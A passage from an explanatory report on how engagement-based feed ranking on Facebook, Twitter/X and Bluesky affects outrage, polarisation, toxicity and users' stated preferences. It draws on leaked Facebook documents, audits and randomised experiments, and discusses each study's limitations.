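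In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes for everyone. People who had seen the outraged feed favoured outrage by about five to one on their first choice, before they had received any likes. People who had seen the neutral feed favoured neutral tweets at first, but their odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% with each round. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for the group that had seen a neutral feed, and this group learned to choose them more often. People can therefore learn restraint from likes as readily as they learn outrage. But the researchers had given participants a reason to chase likes, so the experiments show how people learn from feedback, but not how much they care about it in ordinary life.

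### The loop through the feed

People learn from the feed as well as from their own likes. *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks* sets out a theory of how ranking distorts this learning. People pay special attention to information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group. In a small community, this helps members learn whom to trust and what the group will punish. An engagement-based system responds to this attention by showing people more such posts, whether or not they are typical of the group.

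Suppose 10 of every 100 posts in a user's network attack the other party, and the ranking system gives such posts 25 of every 100 places in the feed. A user who judges by the feed will think these attacks are two and a half times as common as they are. If the user then posts more attacks to fit in, the system has more of them to choose from, and the engagement those posts attract becomes data for the next round of training. The Conversation's *Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other* describes one possible result as "false polarization", where people believe the two sides are further apart than they are.

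The main test of this loop is *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, which reports four preregistered studies with 7,295 participants in a simulated social media environment. Engagement-based algorithms filled feeds with too much in-group, moral and emotional political content. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such content, and this overestimate statistically accounted for a rise in their intention to post it themselves. The evidence is strongest for the early steps, where the researchers controlled the algorithm. It is weaker for the last step, because the studies relied on what participants said they would post and did not directly change their beliefs about what was normal to test whether those beliefs caused the intention.

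The researchers also tried a bridging algorithm, which favours posts approved by people who usually disagree with each other. It reduced in-group, moral and emotional content, but participants then underestimated how common some of that content was. A calmer feed can therefore mislead users too, for example by hiding that many people in their own party are angry about a new law.

The false picture comes partly from ranking and partly from people misreading individual posts. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they felt about what they had just posted, and asked other people to judge the same tweets. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the users reported. Changing the order of a feed would not stop this misreading.

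### Who posts, and what ranking adds

Most people post too little about politics to learn much from the likes they get. In the Twitter sample that Marie and Petersen analysed, 76.8% of users had shared no links to the political news sites on the researchers' lists. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports an eight-week trial on Bluesky in which only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic posts. Engagement ranking did not significantly change how often users engaged with toxic or group-related posts. The trial could rule out large effects but not small ones, and likes have only a small effect on outrage.

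A minority of users could still sustain the loop. Politicians, news outlets and full-time commentators post daily, can see how each post performs, and depend on reach to succeed. Silent users also contribute, since their clicks and pauses affect what the system promotes. But engagement alone does not determine what prolific accounts publish. On the Ukrainian Facebook pages that Kyrychenko and colleagues studied, hostile posts rose from about 10% of the total to 35% after the invasion but earned almost no extra engagement, so the war explains the increase better than any reward from readers.

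Share counts also cannot be used to separate the effect of ranking from people's own preferences. A post near the top of a feed gets more attention whatever it contains, so the 67% overstates readers' appetite for attacks on opponents if Facebook was already promoting them, and understates it if Facebook was demoting them. Rathje and colleagues say they could not tell how the platforms' algorithms contributed. Measuring the effect of ranking requires comparing what the same users see with and without engagement ranking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this on Twitter and found that ranking amplified hostility towards out-groups.

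## What happened when Facebook ranked for connection between people?

Before X gave extra weight to replies between mutual followers, Facebook made a much larger change of the same kind. Facebook's head of News Feed, Adam Mosseri (2018), announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that start conversations and "meaningful interactions between people". Facebook already ranked posts partly by reactions, comments and shares, and it would now also predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions", and no other large platform has tried so openly to rank for belonging.

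Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021.

### Why Facebook made the change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company made the change for users' wellbeing. He cited research suggesting that interacting with other people was better for them than passively watching videos, and said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

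*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz in the Wall Street Journal in September 2021, describes another reason found in the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts about their own lives. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never worked out exactly why activity was falling, but concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of the cause.

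These motives were compatible at first. In a training video, an employee said that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The motives would conflict only if something increased interactions while making Facebook worse for its users.

### What counted as meaningful

Facebook measured success with a points system:

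| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible, using a weighted sum of predictions like X's. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *Ranking for engagement*, by the economists Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, puts the multiplier for people without a direct tie at between 0.3 and 0.5. If a friend's interaction counted in full, a stranger's significant comment was still worth 9 to 15 points, compared with 5 for a friend's "love" reaction, so the type of action could matter more than the closeness of the relationship.

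The friend list was an imperfect guide to closeness too. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe a May 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had made friendship on the site less meaningful. Because the system hid posts from people users had little in common with, adding a friend had almost no downside and had come to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday". Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.

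By Facebook's own measures, the change partly worked. In tests from August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users found posts from close contacts more meaningful and trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had dropped. Company researchers blamed the weight the ranking gave to reshared posts, which contained unusually high levels of misinformation, toxicity and violence.

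Publishers and politicians noticed which posts scored well. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018.

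In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but "you use what works". These accounts are good evidence of how campaigners understood the incentive, but weaker evidence of its size, because the Polish figure is one unnamed party's estimate and a party has reason to blame an algorithm for its own negativity.

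### Points from further down the chain

Politicians' posts could do well in a system meant to favour friends because of "downstream" scoring, which counted the interactions a post was likely to cause after someone reshared it. According to an internal document quoted by Germano and colleagues, the metric gave no value to a user liking a post by a newspaper or by Donald Trump. Such accounts could contribute by posting things that users would reshare for their friends to respond to.

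Suppose a user has a 10% chance of resharing a politician's attack on an opponent, and the reshare would draw four significant comments from friends. At 30 points per comment, the expected downstream value is 0.1 × 4 × 30, or 12 points. An 80% chance of a like adds 0.8 points to a family photograph's score. These numbers are invented, but they show how a target based on friendship could favour material that friends would argue about.

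In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had travelled beyond the original poster's friends and followers. Early tests found that reducing downstream scoring for civic and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other posts. According to her notes of the meeting, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, was a metric Facebook had introduced two years earlier as a sign that people were getting something worthwhile from the site.

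In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

### The weight of an angry face

Facebook's staff also argued for years about the "angry" emoji. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, traced its weight through the documents for the Washington Post:

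| Date | Value of an "angry" reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

Facebook at first gave every emoji reaction the same weight, reasoning that choosing one took more effort than pressing "like" and signalled a stronger emotional response. In an early message reproduced by Nieman Lab (2021), an employee asked whether this would produce more controversial posts than agreeable ones. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news.

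Staff proposed lower weights that year, but the company dropped a worldwide change at the last minute because it would have meant treating some emotions as better than others. The concern had some merit, since posts that make people angry might, as one employee pointed out, be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Later research found that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts, and Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero while raising "love" and "sad" to two likes each.

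Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these improvements. Facebook was adjusting other signals in the same period, such as one-character comments, which had each counted as much as 15 likes.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Post's emphasis on anger because people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. A 2020 document supports this, with weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones. At five points per reaction, anger would supply less than 2% of the points from those three sources. It could not have determined the ranking of the feed as a whole, though it could still raise posts that drew a concentration of angry reactions. Its rarity may also explain why removing it from the scoring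 did not reduce activity. Downstream scoring affected far more of the feed, so Zuckerberg may have had better reason to fear that changing it would reduce engagement.

### What the leaked documents can prove

The documents are strong evidence of which weights Facebook used, what its staff knew and why managers rejected certain changes. They also include results from some of the company's own tests, which are the best evidence in the collection that ranking affected the spread of harmful posts. They contain much less evidence about whether those posts changed anyone's political attitudes.

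Comparisons over time don't settle that question. One security firm found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months. But the period began before the new ranking, with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which alone could have caused a rise. The collection also has gaps. Cameron and colleagues, who published part of it for Gizmodo, call it "unfiltered, if fragmented", and held back two parts of a series explaining the metric because of sensitive information.

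Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a good answer to the claim that Facebook created polarisation, but Facebook's own researchers had made the narrower claim that the new ranking rewarded anger and sensationalism. That could be true even if the divisions were old.

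### Why active users can pull a feed to the extremes

Germano and colleagues built a mathematical model of how such a system could favour extreme content without anyone intending it. In the model, readers want to learn about something with a true answer, such as the benefit of a vaccine. Their opinions and the available articles both follow bell curves centred on the truth. Before clicking, readers can see only which side an article is on. Most prefer their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on articles near the top.

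After reading, some people "highlight" the article by liking or sharing it. A click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a click with a highlight adds 1 + η, where η is the weight on active engagement. People highlight only articles close to their own view, and those with more extreme views do so more often. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that a reader is the kind who highlights is

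p = 1 − exp(−z²/2)

where z is the reader's distance from the centre in standard deviations. This gives 0% at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. An article's expected share of clicks is then roughly proportional to

(1 + η × highlights per click) × how common such articles are

Suppose moderate articles get 0.1 highlights per click and extreme ones get 0.4. If η is 0, the ranking favours neither. If η is 30, the first term is 4 for moderate articles and 13 for extreme ones. The system moves extreme articles up, which makes moderate readers more likely to click on them too. In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 widened the gap between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8. The average distance between what they read and the truth rose from 2.4 to 3.6.

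The result depends on who highlights. When everyone is equally likely to highlight, the same increase in η reduces the gap to 1.3 and the distance from the truth to 1.7, because most readers are near the centre. Germano and colleagues think this describes sport and entertainment better than politics. They cite a study of 10 million American Facebook users in which shares of political news clustered at the two ideological extremes, while shares of lighter news did not. They propose taxing platforms for each highlight, but see no need for the tax on non-political content.

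The conclusion about truth is less secure than the one about polarisation, because the main model places the truth in the middle of the political spectrum. When Germano and colleagues place it far to one side instead, a higher η can bring readers closer to it.

### Surveys from Italy and the United States

Germano and colleagues looked for this effect in survey data by comparing changes in political views before and after January 2018. In Italy, they used 26,558 responses to compare people who relied on the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. In the United States, they used 11,234 responses to compare Facebook users with users of other social media.

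| | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share with non-moderate views before the change | 36% | 19% |
| Extra rise in the exposed group, in percentage points | 4.6 to 5.8 | 4.4 to 7.3 |

The Italian survey also measured affective polarisation, the gap in warmth towards one's own political side and the other. It rose by about 0.12 standard deviations more among internet users. (The paper's text puts this at 0.9, which does not match its own table.)

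These results fit the model, but other explanations remain. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, and Italy held a general election in March 2018. Excluding the months around the vote makes the estimates larger, but they still compare opinions before the election with opinions after it. The American data include only three surveys from before the change, spread over 20 months, and the smallest American estimate could be due to chance.

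Randomised experiments before the 2020 American election also provide contrary evidence. Removing reshares from people's Facebook feeds changed what they read but did not significantly change their political attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that three months was too short, or that attitudes shift only when everybody's feed changes. An experiment that alters a small number of feeds cannot test the second explanation.

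### Testing the mechanism on people

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, including Germano and Gómez, checked the model's assumptions and then tested its prediction. In 2025 they showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten articles about the same event, labelled by political leaning. Participants chose one to read and said whether they would like or share it. About half of those with strong left-wing or right-wing views said they would, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

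Another 1,534 people then used lists that changed as people made their choices. Some lists counted only clicks and were the same for everyone. Others gave likes and shares a weight of 100 and were personalised for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. On the personalised lists, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and these clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist articles. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. Clicks became significantly more extreme on gender, vaccination and immigration, but not on climate change.

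This is limited causal evidence that the loop can work. The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together, so it cannot separate their effects, though the team's simulations suggest that personalisation matters more. Each combination of topic and ranking had only three lists, too few for a significance test that treats each list as one observation. The experiment also measured clicks and did not test whether people's beliefs changed.

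Participants in the experiment could like or share an article but not comment on it, and people in the model promote only what they agree with. Neither therefore covers a post that spreads because its readers object to it. Facebook gave significant comments 30 points even when they were hostile, so the many people who attacked BuzzFeed's list helped it spread.

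## Does engagement ranking amplify posts that users say they do not want?

The people who attacked BuzzFeed's list in the comments helped it spread, but comment counts cannot show whether they would rather not have seen it. To find out whether engagement ranking amplifies unwanted posts, researchers have to ask users about the posts and compare their feeds with and without that ranking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did both on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

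### What Twitter users thought of their ranked feeds

In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then reviewed their roughly twenty tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged whether its author was hostile to the opposing side and reported how the tweet made them feel about each side.

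| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the opposing side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

These figures are in standard deviations, which measure how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied. As a rough guide, if the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time, and a difference of 0.06 that people preferred the ranked tweet about 52% of the time.

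Participants slightly preferred Twitter's choices for the feed as a whole, so engagement ranking did not, overall, show them posts they didn't want. But the political tweets it picked were angrier than the ones participants would have seen without it, and participants wanted them less.

Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey when they used the ranked feed: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent experiment on X in 2023, which also found that switching users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased their engagement.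 People therefore used the ranked feed more even though they liked its political content less.

People tend to see more outrage in tweets than the people who wrote them felt, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets, and found a similar pattern. The sample is a bigger concern, because it was younger than the Twitter users in a national election survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more Democratic (56%, compared with 43%). Participants also rated every tweet, whereas someone scrolling might skip most of them and remember one.

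### A feed built from users' own answers

Milli and colleagues used the users' answers to construct an alternative feed based on stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not. They then kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random.

This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. Nobody used it live, so the audit cannot show whether people would have kept using it.

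Almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. The new feed did not significantly change how the tweets made readers feel about either side.

These answers suggest that many people will ask for hostile posts, depending on whom the posts target, whereas critics of engagement ranking often treat hostility as something people engage with against their better judgement. Milli and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of Facebook, in which ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to the user's own group. That study defined groups by race or religion, and Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side more deliberately than their racial or religious group.

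The researchers also tried a version that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents. Ties are common with only three possible scores, so the rule affected a large part of the feed. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. This version does not rely on users' wishes alone, because the researchers decided that hostility should count against a tweet.

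The pool of tweets seriously limited what people could choose. Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half of them, and people who would have welcomed a polite tweet from an opponent may not have had one to choose. A platform with millions of posts could offer a better selection.

### Users' values and X's choices

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) asked people about their values rather than about individual posts. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a survey on the 19 Schwartz values and installed an extension that collected their "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers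 then estimated which values made a followed account's post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

Schwartz's theory sorts the values into four clusters. X's system most amplified posts about "conservation", which here means tradition, obeying rules and security. It also amplified posts about openness to change, though much less. It demoted posts about the other two clusters, one covering achievement and power and the other covering care for other people and protecting nature.

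The researchers used rank correlations to compare these choices with what people valued. A correlation of 1 means two lists put the 19 values in the same order, and −1 means one list reverses the other. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, with no difference between the parties. The correlation between people's own values and what the system amplified was −0.15. The table splits the results by party.

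| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the system amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts the user liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it describes how ranking changes the mix of posts in a feed rather than the mix itself. Suppose a nurse cares most about helping others, and 30% of the posts from accounts she follows express caring while 10% express security. If ranking changes those shares to 28% and 12%, it has moved her feed away from her values, but the feed still reflects them fairly well.

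The measure is also less direct than the question in the Twitter audit, because someone can value caring above everything else and still open X to read about interest rates. Participants thought the system slightly favoured their own values. The correlation between their values and those they thought it amplified was 0.03 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans.

### Replies and the partisan gap

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what fits their values, but they often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other interaction had been a like, and the predictions had matched what people did, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the positive score. With the weights X published in August 2026, which count a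 reply ten times as much as a like, their share would be about 42%.

This could create a feedback loop. When a Democrat replies angrily to posts about border security, the system has evidence that such posts get replies, so it shows more of them, and some draw another angry reply. Republicans replied to posts slightly closer to their own values, so the same loop would do less to push their feeds away from those values. The posts that drew the most engagement across X also fitted Republicans' values better, which gives Democrats more to argue with.

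The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers matched value labels to 961 interactions by 149 people, of which only about 65 (6.8%) were replies, and they say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. Epstein, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), declined to say whether the partisan gap comes from a larger supply of right-wing posts or a psychological difference between the parties. Some of the gap could also arise even if the system treated everyone identically. It amplified tradition and security, which conservatives generally rate higher than liberals do, so the same amplification would suit Republicans better.

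The preregistered replication found the partisan gap again, but the correlation for Republicans changed from slightly negative to slightly positive. The evidence that X's ranking works against Democrats' values is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works against everyone's.

Press coverage has made the result sound stronger than it is. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reports that people engage more with posts they object to than with posts they find agreeable. In the paper, likes and reposts favour posts that fit people's values in both parties, and only Democrats' replies favour posts that conflict with their values.

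Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, says that giving extra weight to replies between friends has since dealt with the problem. In his August 2026 post, quoted by 404 Media, he described the July change as "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" and said it had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The quoted post doesn't define ragebait or give any data. The "15x" figure is also hard to match to JOPR's reading of the August code, where the weight rises from 5 points to 20, a gain of 15 points but only a fourfold increase. The study's data come from 2024, before the change, so they cannot show whether it worked.

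### Three feeds on Bluesky

Audits of X can only observe a system that X controls. Bluesky, a similar but much smaller network, lets anyone write a ranking algorithm and offer it to users. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* used this feature to run an experiment in the eight weeks around the 2024 American presidential election. The study recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds.

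The first feed was engagement-based. It took the posts with the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, and picked those most like what the user had engaged with before. The second was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", also ranked posts by predicted engagement but adjusted the scores of political and social posts, lowering them for posts that software rated as toxic or that came from very frequent posters, and raising them for posts that made well-reasoned points.

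According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. If such content had made up 25% of the chronological feed, it would have made up about 34% of the engagement feed before the election and about 45% after. People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts.

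Participants' own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly, perhaps partly because of the trial's rules. Participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so anyone who disliked a feed could not stop using it without breaking those rules.

The third feed reduced toxicity and outrage compared with the engagement feed. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement group did. This enjoyment result is the trial's closest evidence on what people want, because the weekly surveys covered enjoyment of the platform and its content but not whether users wanted particular posts.

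The feed's rule for frequent posters applied to anyone who posted more than five times in 24 hours, which the researchers took to be the top 1% of users, and it reset every day. The rule would also have reduced the reach of a reporter who posted often on election night without expressing extreme opinions, although the feed's name suggests a limit on extreme opinions.

Before the trial, the researchers ran a pilot on posts from May 2024, using a simpler formula that multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by a quality score. The score ranged from 0.965 for a purely toxic post to 1.02 for a purely constructive one. A constructive post with about 690 likes tied with a toxic post that had 1,000, so the adjustment was quite gentle.

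| Share of posts in the pilot | Toxic | Constructive |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible Bluesky posts | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Top of the engagement feed | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Top of the adjusted feed | 2.8% | 2.0% |

Each feed in the pilot had only about 250 posts, so the two feeds differed by roughly four toxic posts and three constructive ones. The eight-week trial, with about 20 million posts, is much better evidence. It is also limited, because Bluesky's users lean left and the researchers filtered out hate speech, spam and pornography before ranking any of the feeds. A commercial system that filtered less strictly might amplify worse material.

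The toxicity software is another weak point. One of the pilot's examples of a toxic post was full of expletives but was celebrating that somebody had finally made a 3D graphics program usable.

### Does toxicity cause the engagement?

Toxic posts might rise in an engagement feed because people respond to the toxicity, or because toxic posts tend to be about subjects people would discuss anyway. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by removing toxic content. In summer 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install an extension with a deliberately vague description. The extension recorded everyone's normal use for two weeks, then began hiding toxic text from 391 of the participants on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. It hid any post, comment or reply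 that a detection model predicted more than 30% of people would call toxic.

Over six weeks, the extension hid 7% of what these users would have seen and lowered the average toxicity score by 73%. On Twitter, a hidden post typically vanished within half a second of loading, often before the user had scrolled to it. The platforms could not detect this, so they went on recommending the same mix of posts.

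People who saw less toxicity used the platforms slightly less. A combined index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The effect was largest on Facebook, where people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9%) and saw 27% fewer advertisements, compared with 6% fewer on Twitter. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, so a platform that reduces toxicity may lose some of its users' time to competitors that don't. Their own posts and comments became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

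Engagement could have fallen simply because hiding 7% of posts left users with less to engage with. The experiment had no third group whose extension hid posts at random. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that the mix of topics barely changed, and that an earlier experiment on Facebook cut people's exposure to like-minded content without affecting the time they spent there.

Their second experiment is better evidence against the objection. They showed posts to 4,120 people, gave some of them more toxic posts, and recorded who clicked to read the comments. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click, an increase of 18%, although clicking took time and earned them nothing.

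The same people then said how much they would have to be paid to read similar posts in future. They seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though the evidence is only suggestive. Swearing in a post that wasn't hateful did not change the amount they asked for, and they found the post more entertaining than the clean version. "Toxic" therefore covers some posts that people click on but would rather avoid, as well as some that they click on and enjoy. The detection model's developers warn that it can overreact to swearing, so a filter based on its scores will remove some of both.

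This result and that of the Bluesky trial, where a less toxic feed did not significantly reduce activity, can both be right. An effect as small as 0.054 standard deviations could have gone undetected in the Bluesky trial. The interventions also differed, since the adjusted Bluesky feed chose new posts to fill the gaps, while the extension only moved up whatever came next.

### Amplified compared with what?

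The four studies use the idea of amplification differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

| Study | Platform and period | Comparison | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, early 2023 | The ten newest posts from followed accounts | Users' ratings of each post |
| Epstein and colleagues | X, autumn 2024 | Posts from followed accounts | Values, labelled by a language model |
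| *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* | Bluesky, autumn 2024 | A chronological feed, and a sample of all English posts | Outrage, politics and toxicity, labelled by software |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, 2022 | The same feed with toxic posts left in | Use of the platforms |

A chronological feed is a convenient baseline, but it is biased towards the accounts that post most. Suppose a user follows one activist who posts 40 times a day and ten friends who each post once. The activist fills 80% of the chronological feed. If a ranking system cuts that share to 50%, it has demoted the activist by the usual definition. Compared with a feed that gives each of the eleven accounts equal space, it has amplified the activist more than fivefold. Both comparisons are accurate, so a company and its critics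 could each cite the one that supports their case.

On Bluesky, the chronological feed closely matched the mix of posts across the whole English-language platform, so the engagement feed exaggerated outrage compared with either one.

Past ranking also affects the chronological feed. People follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors learn to write the kinds of posts it promotes. If hostile posts do well for years, more of them will appear in chronological feeds too, and an audit that compares the two feeds at a single point in time will miss that part of the effect. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which may cause their figures to understate how much ranking has changed what people see.

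In an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, Kalra (2025) replaced some users' ranked feeds with randomly chosen posts, so the comparison didn't depend on whom people followed. These users' exposure to hateful content about minorities fell by 27%, but they also used the platform 35% less, which may account for some of the drop. They shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, which suggests that some of the demand for such material comes from users and persists when the algorithm stops promoting it. A random feed is also worse in other ways, and few people would choose one just to avoid hate speech.

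### When an unwelcome post is worth seeing

Some of the mismatch that the study found may be good for users, because a feed that matched their values perfectly would show them only content that agrees with those values. Epstein told 404 Media that such "value echo chambers" would be "a very scary and dark reality". Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, told Stanford University that feeds should neither favour confrontation nor flatter people by showing them only what they agree with.

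The correlations cannot show how much engagement ranking amplifies posts that users say they do not want. A farmer who values tradition might see a careful argument for limiting pesticides, or a post that calls farmers poisoners. If a language model gives both posts the same value labels, they count as equally misaligned with the farmer's values. By this measure, X could improve its score with Democrats by hiding every Republican from them. Something close to this happened when Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences.

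The results from Twitter make the generous interpretation harder to accept for political posts. The ranked feed made users feel worse about the other side and amplified anger more than any other emotion, which we would not expect if it had mainly been introducing people to reasonable opponents. Feeling worse about opponents can be justified, though. A reader who learns that a politician took bribes has good reason to think less of that politician, and the post that broke the news will probably be angry.

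A survey could separate these cases by asking readers whether they agree with each post and whether they are glad to have seen it. The Twitter audit asked something close to the second question, but its stated-preference feed used the answers without accounting for whether readers agreed with the posts. Posts that readers disagree with but are glad to have seen would be the best evidence that a feed is exposing them to useful disagreement. A large weight on replies mistakenly promotes posts that readers reply to, disagree with and wish they had never seen.

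## Does engagement ranking crowd out reasoning and accurate belief?

Readers can also be glad they saw a post that misinformed them. A satisfaction survey would count that post as a success, so critics who worry about the quality of public thinking need other evidence. These critics claim that engagement ranking fills feeds with less reasoned material, that people think less carefully while scrolling, and that they end up with less accurate beliefs. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, someone might see many foolish posts without believing any of them, and a well-argued but one-sided feed could mislead a careful reader.

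### How much reasoning do ranked feeds contain?

Few studies have measured reasoning in feeds directly. The Bluesky pilot did, but the shortage of constructive posts at the top of its engagement feed was only one or two posts. The evidence that engagement ranking amplifies anger is much stronger, but how angry a post is doesn't determine whether it contains a good argument.

Research cited in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) found, however, that chronological feeds increased people's exposure to untrustworthy and extreme sources. A platform that replaced its ranking with a chronological feed might therefore show its users less outrage but more unreliable news.

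Politics and news also made up only a small fraction of what people saw on Facebook, according to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, which used 2020 data on every active adult user in the United States. A careful argument about tax policy therefore competes mostly with non-political posts.

### Do people stop thinking about accuracy?

People sometimes share headlines that they would recognise as false if asked. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* compares two explanations. The inattention account is that people don't consider accuracy when they decide what to share. The other explanation is that they know the story is false and share it anyway, perhaps to cause trouble.

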